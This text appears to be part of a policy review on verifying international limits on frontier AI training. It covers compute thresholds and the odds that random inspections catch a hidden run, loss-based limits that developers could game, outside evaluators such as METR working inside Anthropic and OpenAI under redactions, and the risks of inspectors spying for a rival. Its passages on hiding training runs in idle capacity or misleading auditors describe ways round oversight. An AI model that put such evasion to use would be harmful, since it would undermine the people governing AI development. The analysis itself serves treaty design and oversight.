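The article summarises Kaplan (2026), a paper of 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single run. The size of one run is therefore a poor predictor of the model's capabilities, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for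 AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for producing training data.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended that American regulators lower their threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs of training compute. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in because they used the higher threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

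A lower limit would cover more of the dangerous models but make cheating harder to detect.

| At the suspected data centre | Limit of 10²⁶ | Limit of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for a run at the limit | 29 days | 3 days |
| Share of 90 days' capacity | 32% | 3.2% |
| Chance that 20 random checks include part of the run | Over 99.9% | 48% |
| Could the 7% of idle time hide a run? | No | Yes, two of them |
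| Could the host complete a run during a five-day wait? | No | Yes |

At the lower limit, inspectors would need about 92 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of picking part of the run. They would also have to watch smaller sites, since 10,000 chips could complete such a run in 29 days. Dean and Larsen estimate that strict auditing could keep errors in a company's accounts to about 6 per cent, even if the company tried to mislead the auditors. That would be accurate enough for the higher limit but not the lower one.

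backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He noted that Anthropic was describing "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more. His estimates for particular models were guesses, but a limit that missed many capable models might still catch the most dangerous ones. Harack and colleagues had also assumed rapid progress in algorithms when they judged that verification was possible. Their plan covers small data centres as well as large ones, which makes it more robust but also requires much more equipment and access.

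Governments could instead limit a model's capabilities directly. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities, 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss alone could therefore have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make their loss look worse and lose little by it, since customers do not pay for a better loss.

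Kaplan therefore wants to combine loss with tests of finished models and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. This is a sensible improvement for a company's own evaluators, but inspectors from a rival country would have to ask for access to unreleased models. As the amount of compute becomes a worse guide to danger, inspectors have to look more closely at what developers most want to hide.

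### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to an outside team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, including information about compute and training. The team's six members have company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions.

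OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR, in its November statement *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

The first results from Anthropic show both the value and the limits of such access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that it said could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions, say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible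 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A state that has faced a challenge inspection can also ask for secrets to be deleted from the report, but only if they are unrelated to chemical weapons. At Anthropic, much of the redacted material was the evidence. Readers can decide to trust METR's judgement without seeing that evidence, but a government deciding whether to slow its own AI programme would probably want stronger proof that its rival was complying.

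METR's job is also much easier than a foreign inspector's would be. Anthropic invited METR in and has an interest in the arrangement working, whereas a government hiding a training run would try to mislead its inspectors. Redactions keep METR's readers from learning Anthropic's secrets, but METR's staff have already seen them. If an inspector secretly worked for a rival's intelligence service, as some did in Iraq, the rival would have the secrets before anyone wrote a report.

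An international staff like the OPCW's would reduce that danger but would be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that OPCW and nuclear inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Any leading laboratory would also benefit from hiring an inspector who had spent several years inside its competitors. That inspector could bring the competitors' methods to the new job, even without having spied for a government.

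### Better monitoring can reveal more

Better technology would help inspectors, but Daley argues that it could also make an agreement harder to reach. AI that detects a hidden training run could also work out a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking reports, especially if it combined them with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. A government would have to worry about what a rival could learn from stored data in ten years as well as today. It would therefore offer less data, and its rival, less sure that it was complying, would ask for more access.

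This would make it harder to strike the balance between detection and exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. Even if the neutral data centre reported only whether a job broke the rules, a rival could still learn from the timing of those reports and from its own spies. Daley wants designers to measure how much information each method reveals, including when someone combines the answers to many questions. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but doing so for a whole treaty against a determined government would be much harder.

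He warns about incentives but has no data on how often better monitoring has prevented an agreement. The British trials are a partial counterexample, since better ways of shielding secrets made Britain more confident about admitting inspectors.

Daley recommends joint tests before negotiators settle their positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban treaty, but AI is changing too fast for that. He suggests short rounds of testing, which governments could begin separately or leave to unofficial groups. A government could start with a test at one of its own sites, as Britain did. It could hide a training run in one of its data centres and send in a team of its own experts to find the run and steal whatever secrets they could.
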